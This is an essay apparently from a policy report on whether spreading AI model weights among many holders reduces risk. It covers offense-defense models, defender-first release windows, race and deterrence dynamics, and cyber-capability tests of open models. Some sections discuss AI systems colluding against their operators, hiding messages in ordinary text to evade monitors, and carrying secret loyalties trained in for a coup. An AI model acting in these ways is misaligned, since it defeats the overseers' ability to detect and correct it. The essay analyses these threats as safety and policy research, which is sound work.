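A hospital that uses an AI model to repair its systems is safer only if it finishes the repair before an attack, and the attacker may be using the same model. Whether adding holders lowers the risk from each holder therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders get a useful model first, and on which of them can use it faster.

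A smaller version of this argument took place in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and fake reviews in large quantities. Critics replied with an argument borrowed from computer security, that attackers would build their own version anyway and defenders needed the model to prepare. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica to show how easily a criminal could make one. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined when the critics' reply holds.

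### When sharing knowledge helps defenders

How much each side gains from wider access depends largely on what it would know anyway. Publication gives little to attackers who could discover the same thing themselves or who lack the skill to use it. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Weights likewise matter most to people who can run a model but could never afford to train one. That describes many criminal gangs and most of the small organizations that need protecting.

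Defenders also need a fix that works and an easy way to distribute it. Software defenders usually have both, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system by hand, building by building. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. A centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium for a bomb but doesn't help its neighbor build a better bunker.

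Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble the locks more often than the software, because AI imitates people and so exploits social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and no software patch can remove the habit of trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

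Many of the models people argue about in 2026 find flaws in software, the field where Shevlane and Dafoe thought openness worked best. This helps the pluralist case in cybersecurity, but not in biology. It also depends on a condition they set, that the software's maker gets time to write a patch first.

### When both sides improve together

An open release makes attackers and defenders more capable on the same day, but the two effects may not cancel. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows why. Suppose a program has N undiscovered flaws, of which an attacker finds A and a defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws it found that the defender missed, on average A × (N − D)/N.

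Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender are equally good at finding them. If each finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds nine, the average falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. Equal improvement helps the attacker until both sides find half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

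Greater spending by both sides can also help the defender on a battlefield. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's 1940 invasion plan exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

Some contests don't shift in the defender's favor as both sides spend more. If a ship's interceptors each have an 80 percent chance of stopping a missile, ten missiles against ten interceptors leave an average of two that get through, and a hundred against a hundred leave twenty. More spending on both sides means more hits, because interceptors get in each other's way if a ship launches too many. The balance shifts toward the defender only if the defender can cover every point of attack and covering a point is enough to protect it.

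Software may meet those conditions. A shared model could even help, because attackers and defenders who run the same weights will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such overlap favors the defender. The similarity between copies makes them more likely to fail together, but here it would be an advantage.

However, the formula treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, and it leaves out new ones. In practice, many users install patches late, and companies write new code all the time. The model also doesn't show how close real defenders are to finding half of their flaws, so it can't predict whether the next improvement will help or hurt them.

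### What an attacker could get anyway

Developers who want to publish a model often point out that similar ones are already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a release's marginal risk as the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If an attacker has a good substitute, the marginal risk may be close to zero even though the model is dangerous.

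OpenAI compared its open model gpt-oss with existing technology before releasing it in August 2025. It gave this comparison extra weight because it could do so little after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss alongside three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that other leading open models did about as well.

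The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small steps can add up to a large one. If each new open model makes a successful attack 5 percent more likely than the previous one did, ten releases raise the chance by 63 percent, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model added very little. Shevlane and Dafoe's remedy was for researchers to ignore that somebody else is about to publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

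The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that few evaluators make the comparison systematically. It adds that a test on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, because users may retrain the model later. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still listed the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

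The comparison also requires specifying the attacker, which Zhang complains that developers often fail to do. An intelligence service that can steal weights gains little from a public release, while an amateur who can't may gain a great deal.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey (2026) builds a model around this difference in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminal groups, can steal weights, distill a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a model released abroad. Opportunistic attackers mostly act only when access is cheap and easy. Distributed defenders are the many companies, public bodies and volunteer programmers who look after their own systems, often without the money or legal freedom to get access in the ways sophisticated adversaries do.

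A developer in this model has four options. It can keep the weights and offer controlled access. It can give selected defenders the AI model for a while and then publish it. It can publish at once with safeguards, such as trained refusals, that a skilled user can remove. Or it can publish with minimal restrictions.

While the developer withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for a substitute good enough for the task. Each group finds one at a constant yearly rate, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years and its chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt). In Commey's baseline, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43.

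He then adds up how long each group has the capability, giving later years less weight. With a discount rate ρ, a group with rate λ can expect λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)) discounted years of access. This total rises with λ whatever ρ is, so withholding gives adversaries more access time than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. At the baseline, with ρ at 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups the maximum of 2.86.

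So a developer that withholds a model to protect people may leave its most capable adversaries better equipped than those people. This supports the pluralist case, but it concerns only the gap between the two groups. Release closes the gap by giving defenders another 0.95 discounted years and adversaries another 0.77, which the adversaries will use to do harm.

Comparing adversaries' and defenders' waiting times may leave out the group that gains most from release, opportunistic attackers. For a model of usefulness q, release raises a group's expected capability after t years by q × e^(−λt), the model's usefulness multiplied by the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute. At the baseline rates, with q at 1, release adds 0.39 after one year for sophisticated adversaries, 0.50 for defenders, and close to 1 for opportunistic attackers, who have almost no way of getting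 a substitute.

Release helps defenders even less if they find substitutes faster than adversaries do. Commey works through a case in which adversaries find substitutes at a yearly rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5. After a year of withholding, adversaries have an 18 percent chance of having found one and defenders a 78 percent chance. Release raises both to 100 percent, so adversaries gain 0.82 units of capability and defenders 0.22, a ratio of 3.7. Defenders could be faster if law-abiding firms can buy a rival service that turns criminals away.

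The effect of release depends on how useful the model is to each group, as well as how fast each group finds substitutes. Suppose adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defense. Release then adds 0.68 for adversaries and 0.61 for defenders, even though adversaries find substitutes four times as fast.

Commey shows that even when an adversary already has an adequate substitute, control is still better than release if the opportunistic misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh the help release would have given defenders. In a simplified version of the model, faster substitution by adversaries always strengthens the case for release, but if opportunistic misuse is bad enough, no rate of substitution makes release the better option.

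Safeguards that experts can remove may still be worth including for the same reason. In the baseline, Commey assumes that they deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make legitimate defensive work 13 percent less effective. With those numbers, safeguarded weights do much better than minimally restricted ones, even though every sophisticated adversary in the model removes the safeguards.

### The defender-first window

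*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) uses the term "differential access" for deliberately giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers get. A developer might, for instance, lend a bug-finding agent to vetted security researchers and open-source programmers before wider release. Similarly, researchers who find a software flaw tell the software's maker privately and typically wait 90 days before telling the public.

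According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), private disclosure of a flaw works under three conditions. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the maker must patch it before attackers rediscover it, and users must install the patch before attackers can turn it into an attack. AI weakens all three, so controlling when people learn about each flaw no longer gives defenders enough of a head start. Landolt and colleagues therefore suggest controlling when each side gets the model.

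In Landolt and colleagues' model, a laboratory chooses how long defenders have a new AI to themselves, and an attacker and a defender then race over a few software flaws in weekly rounds. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, a working method of attack. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Each side's chance of completing a step in a given week depends on which AI it has. Nobody has measured these chances, so Landolt and colleagues had five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimate them from benchmark results.

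When both sides had the same AI, upgrading it from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, raised attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare score hardly changed, going from −13.8 to −13.2. When the attacker was one generation behind, attack frequency fell to 0.26 and the defender's score improved to −9.5. The best delay window for the release of Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, though its length depends on an assumed cost of delay. Having some window was better than having none in 80 to 95 percent of random draws from the experts' range of estimates.

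Landolt and colleagues say equal access is a problem because the defender has more steps to complete. Their average estimates for each step add up to about 39 weeks for an attacker with GPT-4o to build an exploit and about 35 for a defender to ship a patch. With Mythos Preview, the totals are 7 and 10 weeks. The defender loses its lead partly because the simulated experts also thought that newer models had improved more at attack than at defense. A future model that improved mainly at writing and testing patches might make equal access look much less dangerous.

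The model also keeps the attacker a generation behind for as long as the laboratory likes. Commey drops that assumption. A window gives defenders a real head start only if they deploy their protection before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a yearly rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

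μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose defenders take two years on average to deploy (a rate of 0.5 per year) and adversaries take three months on average to find substitutes (a rate of 4). A one-year window then succeeds only 11 percent of the time. Lengthening the window hardly helps, since even one that never closed would succeed only one time in nine. Faster deployment helps much more. If defenders took about five months on average (a rate of 2.5), the one-year window would succeed 38 percent of the time.

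With the 24-week window and Commey's baseline rates, this formula gives defenders about a 58 percent chance of winning the race. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4, the chance falls to 37 percent. The formula covers only defenders selected for the program. A small water company outside the program benefits if its software supplier is in it and ships the patches, but otherwise the company has to wait.

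### Why substitutes keep coming

Commey takes the speed of substitution as given. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) helps explain where many substitutes come from. It models AI development as a race in which each team cares about its position relative to its best-placed rival. A team that publishes its model gains from outsiders' improvements and from a better reputation, which attracts recruits, but its rivals also learn from the model. The team will publish if it gains more than its best-placed rival does.

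Suppose the leader is at 10 and a follower is at 6. If the follower publishes, it might gain 2 while the leader, who has little to learn, gains 0.5, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 2.5. If the leader publishes, it might gain 1 while the follower gains 3, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 2. This gives the follower a reason to publish and the leader a reason not to. It fits the current split between closed American models and open Chinese ones, although Chinese government support for open models could also explain part of that split.

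If the model is right, a frontier laboratory that withholds its weights should expect a trailing competitor to publish a similar model before long. That weakens the case for permanent control. It also changes the race between attackers and defenders, because a rival's open release gives both a substitute on the same day. Commey's formulas treat attackers' and defenders' waiting times as independent and, as he acknowledges, exclude such shared events. If most substitutes arrive through open releases, withholding may give attackers a smaller advantage than his calculations suggest, provided defenders can run the models they download.

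Mladenovic and colleagues measure social welfare as total scientific progress and leave out any harm from misuse. By that measure, any publication that helps somebody make progress counts as an improvement. Their model can help predict whether weights will spread, but it can't help a government judge whether the spread is safe.

### Which policy wins, and under what assumptions

In Commey's baseline, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, with a welfare score of −1.07. Safeguarded open weights score −1.11, controlled access −1.46, and minimally restricted weights −1.96. He warns against treating the window's length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

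He then varied thirteen inputs at once and calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6 percent of the combinations, a defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. A defender-first window also ends in publication, so some form of open release was best in about 82 percent of the combinations.

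Open release won in 82 percent of the input combinations that Commey chose to examine, but he had no data showing that the combinations were equally likely, so 82 percent is not the probability that open release is right. Controlled access won in only 7.7 percent of combinations when he narrowed the ranges of the inputs, but in 32.3 percent when he widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 percent. A defender-first window came out ahead in 642 combinations, but its margin was less than 0.01 in 118 of them.

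The scan is more useful for seeing which assumptions matter. The table gives the share of points where controlled access was the best policy, for low and high values of four inputs.

| Assumption | Lowest quarter of range | Highest quarter of range |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which adversaries find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Harm from opportunistic attackers | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| One-time losses from controlled systems, such as a breach at the provider | 25.8% | 12.7% |
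| Everyday benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |

Opportunistic misuse has by far the largest effect on the results. The argument that serious attackers will get a model anyway is about how quickly they can find a substitute, which matters less here than how much damage everyone else would do. The protection each additional defender contributes also matters a lot for safeguarded open weights, whose share of wins rises from 26.8 to 60.4 percent as that contribution increases.

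These results barely account for catastrophes. Commey represents the lasting harm of a release as a one-time expected loss, which for safeguarded weights is at most 0.65 units in the main scan and 0.90 in the widest one. At the baseline, the everyday benefits of safeguarded weights over controlled access total about 0.74 units. If releasing a model added a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster causing 1,000 units of harm, the expected loss would be 1 unit, which is above the maximum for safeguarded weights in even the widest scan. The scan is therefore a better guide to models that help with fraud and ordinary hacking than to one that could help someone start a pandemic.

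Better estimates would narrow the ranges, but Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long different kinds of defenders take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them
- how long it takes to get from having a model to having tested protection in place
- how many attackers would act only if the weights were public, and how much harm they would do
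- how much protection extra participants add, and how the cost of turning a model into an attack compares with the cost of turning it into protection
- how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) has since studied an actual defender-first program and provided some evidence about how defenders use early access. The most often quoted number, how many months open models trail closed ones, doesn't measure any of the six. An adversary may steal a closed model long before a comparable open one is released, and a hospital may need another year after that release to make any use of the open model.

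## Whether rivals restrain a holder that seeks to dominate

Patching can keep a criminal gang out of a hospital's systems, but it helps much less against a company or government that wants to take over a country. People who favor many holders mostly expect the other holders to prevent such a takeover. Whether they could depends on how it would happen.

### How one holder could come to dominate

A holder might come to dominate through a lead that grows by itself, as in Buterin's arithmetic. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the belief that the first country to build AI as good as people at every mental task will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. Such an AI could do AI research, so each improvement would speed up the next. If it made research ten times as fast, a developer six months ahead would be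 five years ahead at the old pace.

A second holder can restrain a leader that seeks to dominate if it is close behind. A fifth holder makes it more likely that some rival is close, but a hundredth, probably running a downloaded model, does nothing to shorten the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that finishing first would bring complete domination. If it doesn't, they note, other countries could at least resist together and might catch up in time. This somewhat supports the case for many holders, but the holders in this argument are countries with armies and industries.

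In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a route to seizing power that needs no lead over foreign rivals. Seizing a state has always required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. A leader whose AI systems can do these jobs no longer needs their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI workforces that are openly loyal to one person, and about a few people having sole access to the best AI for strategy, hacking and weapons design. They also worry that an insider could train secret loyalties into a model, which could then pass them on to the successors it helps to build.

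A foreign holder is little help against a coup of this kind. A Chinese frontier model would not stop an American president from replacing disobedient officers with machines, nor would an American one protect China's citizens from their government. Holders inside the country, such as a legislature, the courts, an opposition party or a second developer, could help more by using AI to spot the plot and organize resistance. Davidson and colleagues want several independent bodies to have access to the strongest systems. Controlled access would be enough for a court unless the plotters controlled the developer and cut the court off, in which case the court would need its own copy of the weights.

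Having several suppliers could also limit the damage from a secret loyalty. If one developer provides all of an army's AI, one hidden instruction might turn the whole army. If five developers each provide a fifth, a plotter who corrupts one of them still faces the other four fifths, provided the other developers didn't train their models on the corrupted one. With a hundred suppliers, each would provide very little of the force, but someone would have to vet them all. Private citizens with downloaded weights could test a model for hidden loyalties and publish what they found, though they could do little against the army itself.

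### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Rivals might also stop a dangerous project before it finishes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A country that tries to build AI strong enough to dominate the others can expect them to disable the project. They could begin by spying on it and secretly sabotaging its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on its data centers or power supply, and bomb them as a last resort. A single determined rival may be enough. Governments that expect this response should not think the attempt worthwhile.

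A rival can do all of this without holding frontier weights. Sabotage takes spies, hackers and missiles, and a state without a frontier model has, if anything, more reason to use them. So the theory supports having several powerful states, which already exist, but gives little reason to distribute more copies of the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose giving everybody else access. They warn that spreading AI systems capable of hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe, and they would keep advanced chips and weights away from those actors.

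Critics doubt that rivals would notice in time. Satellite images can show a data center, but not whether people or AI systems are doing the research inside, or whether they have found a better algorithm. Supporters can reply that a project of this size employs thousands of people and leaks like any other, and that fear of discovery is enough to deter the leader. This reply is reasonable if progress is slow, but if the decisive stage takes a few weeks, a spy's report may arrive after it is over.

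Escalation is a more serious worry. A government that loses a data center may think a war has begun, particularly if its army was using the same building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks from AI, for much the same reason that Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage, because no state wants to be at the mercy of a rival's AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into permanent dominance. They argue that capable states would threaten sabotage with or without a doctrine, so governments should make the threats less dangerous, for example by building data centers far from cities and agreeing on inspections. This is a good argument for taking such measures, but it doesn't show that they would work.

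Additional rivals make it more likely that a dangerous project is stopped, but also that a harmless one is attacked by mistake. Suppose each rival has an independent 50 percent chance of detecting and stopping a dangerous project. One rival stops it half the time, and four stop it 94 percent of the time. But suppose each also has an independent 2 percent chance every year of mistakenly attacking a harmless project. With four rivals, the yearly chance of a mistaken attack is nearly 8 percent. The number of projects also grows with the number of holders. If all holders watch each other, two holders make two pairs of watcher and target, five make 20, and a hundred make 9,900.

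Rivals may also wait for one another to act, because the saboteur alone bears the losses and the danger while every rival shares the benefit. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If a rival would lose a fifth as much by acting as it would gain from having the project stopped, a lone rival always acts. When two rivals decide separately and behave alike, the chance that neither acts is 4 percent. With five rivals, the chance that none acts is 13 percent, and with a hundred it is nearly 20 percent. Adding rivals can therefore make intervention less likely, though allies who talk to each other can avoid much of the problem.

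### More runners in a race

Rivals that cannot stop the leader may try to overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models such a race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

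A lone team has nobody to beat, so it takes every precaution and the risk is zero. With n teams, each of which knows only its own capability c, the best choice is

s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e),

or 1 if that is smaller. Each extra team makes everyone cut more corners. But it also gives the field another chance of containing a very capable team, which can afford to be careful and still win. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

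| Teams | Full enmity, μ = 1 | Low enmity (e = 0.1), μ = 1 | Full enmity, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 39.4% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 40.5% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

Adding a third team improves safety if the teams hardly mind losing to one another, or if differences in skill matter much more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety, as they do when μ is 6. In both cases, the benefit is gone once there are five teams. If e is zero, extra teams always help, but then they are barely competing.

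The other two versions of the model support the pluralist case less. When teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, adding teams never lowers the risk. When teams know all teams' capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. Adding teams tends to shrink that lead and so raise the risk. At full enmity, cutting the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 90 percent.

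A rival has to be close to the leader to check it, but in the model a close rival also makes the leader careless. This doesn't settle whether rivals help, because the model leaves out domination and counts a safe win by a lone team as a complete success, even if that team goes on to rule everybody else. The model also describes teams trying to build the next system, which most people who download weights are not doing.

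*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would rather stop than race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically important work. A state that pauses takes maximum precautions, while one that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers. Whether the states prefer to stop depends on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad losing control would be (C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1).

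In a simplified version, two equal states compete, the loser gets nothing, and a state racing alone always wins. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5 if a safe win is worth 1. A state that breaks the pause has a 15 percent chance of losing control, so it gets 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is the harm from losing control. Breaking the pause is therefore better only if C is below 2.3. If the loser instead keeps 30 percent of the winner's benefit, the threshold falls to 1.3. States find it easier to stop when they fear each other less or fear losing control more.

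Roussel and colleagues find four kinds of outcome in the full model. When C is high enough, both states pause out of self-interest. When C is low, both race, even if they expect the race to end badly, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, each state may be willing to pause if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader may prefer to pause while the weaker state sees a chance to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is still limited but growing, because experts and the public increasingly take the danger seriously.

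They model only two states because few have the chips and researchers. A pause would be harder with more states. In the simplified model, if five equal states all pause, each has only a 20 percent chance of winning, so each gains by cheating unless C is above 4.3. With a hundred states, the threshold is 5.6. That calculation ignores how much harder it would be to check whether a hundred states are keeping their word.

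Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the usual case for racing overrates victory and underrates disaster. That case treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and being left behind 0, so each side races whatever the other does. They also argue that a country's decision to race makes its opponent more likely to race, while cooperation, and perhaps some careful deterrence, could make it less likely. If they are right, close rivals needn't end up in a reckless race, but there would have to be few enough of them to reach an agreement and check that the others were keeping it.

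### Whether the AI systems would check one another

We have assumed so far that AI systems do what their holders want. If some don't, the others might restrain them, as Altman hoped in 2015, or join them, as Finnveden feared.

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that people too easily imagine many superhuman AIs acting as one. A conspiracy among systems with different training, knowledge and tasks is fragile, because any one of them can ruin it by reporting it. The operator can make conspiracy harder by rewarding one system for finding faults in another's work and by wiping their memories so that they can't build trust from past dealings. If each system has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing a plot, ten systems will keep it secret 35 percent of the time and fifty will do so 0.5 percent of the time.

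The argument depends on the systems being independent. Fifty copies of one model, given the same evidence, may all make the same choice, in which case the plot stays secret 90 percent of the time. Drexler is therefore arguing for variety among models, and his argument relies on an operator who decides what each system sees and remembers. A single careful laboratory could do much of this, perhaps with a rival's model as one of the inspectors, but a thousand holders who never speak to one another could not, even with far more systems running.

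Lewis Hammond and colleagues give reasons for caution in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They distinguish collusion from conflict, in which systems with different goals fight, and from miscoordination, in which systems with the same goal get in each other's way. One of their examples of collusion is from Germany, where economists found that when two fuel stations competed, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. This can happen without anyone telling the programs to fix prices. Language models can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which would make a plot harder to expose than the 10 percent in the example suggests.

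Keeping fuel prices high is very different from taking over a country, and it is a repeated game in which each program sees the other's move within minutes. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that separate ownership is enough to stop systems from colluding. Systems that don't collude can also be dangerous, because those that faithfully serve hostile owners could escalate a quarrel faster than the owners can follow.

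### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, Anthropic tried to restrain a powerful government while its competitors were free to supply that government instead. American defense agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

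These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could refuse to sign a contract, but it had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not see directly how the department was using the model. Controlled access can thus give a developer much less control over a government than over an ordinary customer.

On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" which had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the department applied the label.

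In an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, employees of Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI urged their managements to refuse the same demands, and argued that the department was using each company's fear that another would give in. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that employees of both companies, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and that several technology trade associations did too.

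On the night of February 27, Altman announced an agreement to deploy OpenAI's models on the department's classified network. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule. It said its contract, its safeguards and existing law would still rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons acting without required human control. It also opposed the label on Anthropic and asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer. Whether OpenAI preserved the restraint depends largely on how much the law already forbids, which Anthropic and the department disagreed about in the case of surveillance.

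The courts have divided over the government's response. In August, the district court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, but stressed that the department was free to choose another vendor. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and that the company's motives don't matter. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in mid-November.

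The department has a serious argument. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority held that balancing the competing risks is a job for the president and the secretary. A private company with a veto over an elected government's army would itself be a worrying concentration of power. Having several suppliers is a real protection for a government that fears domination by its supplier.

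Having more suppliers has the opposite effect when a supplier is trying to restrain the government. A sole supplier can block the government by refusing, unless the government can force it to cooperate. If there are several suppliers, all of them have to refuse. If each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all refuse is 51 percent with three suppliers, 33 percent with five and 11 percent with ten. Hegseth made this point when he mentioned the other vendors. The label also adds a penalty for refusing. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

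On balance, having several suppliers probably weakened this check, because the department could replace the one that refused. But a monopoly might not have held out, since a government with no other supplier has more reason to use compulsion, and Hegseth had already raised the Defense Production Act. The existence of other companies also gave Anthropic outside allies, including people who understood the technology and could speak against their own employers' commercial interest.

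Open weights would further weaken developers' ability to restrain a government, because a government that can download a good enough model doesn't have to ask any developer for access. A court or an opposition party could download the model too, but the government would have far more computers to run it on and would also control the army.

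## Whether extra copies are real counterweights: gaps in capability and compute, and shared failures

Holders of model weights can check one another only if they are comparably strong and don't all fail on the same occasion. A court that downloads a model to monitor its government, for example, gets one some months behind the best and needs expensive computers to run it. If the model has a blind spot, every other court that downloaded it has the same one. Researchers have measured both the gaps in strength and the shared failures.

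### How far open models trail

Since 2023, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well models can hack. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, matches each leading open model with closed models that performed about as well and counts the months between their releases. The 70 short tasks it used range from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that call for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

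AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far along the path as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for the open models it had tested through most of 2025.

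AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no defenders watching them, and a model that stalls halfway may lack hacking skill or just be bad at following a long plan. AISI didn't tune its setup for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The open models had only caught up with closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps. A bigger uncertainty, which the study couldn't resolve, was whether open models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

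In the same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 before its developer, Moonshot, published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

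The gap was wider on a test of writing exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious outcome is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. These results were preliminary, and the agencies estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from this one test. The agencies had also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer of those closed models would get less capability than the scores suggest.

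Since then, Z.ai has released GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot has released Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights followed in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi is the first open model to match Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new and better protected networks. So an open model has reached the level of the spring's jumps, and AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has stayed about the same.

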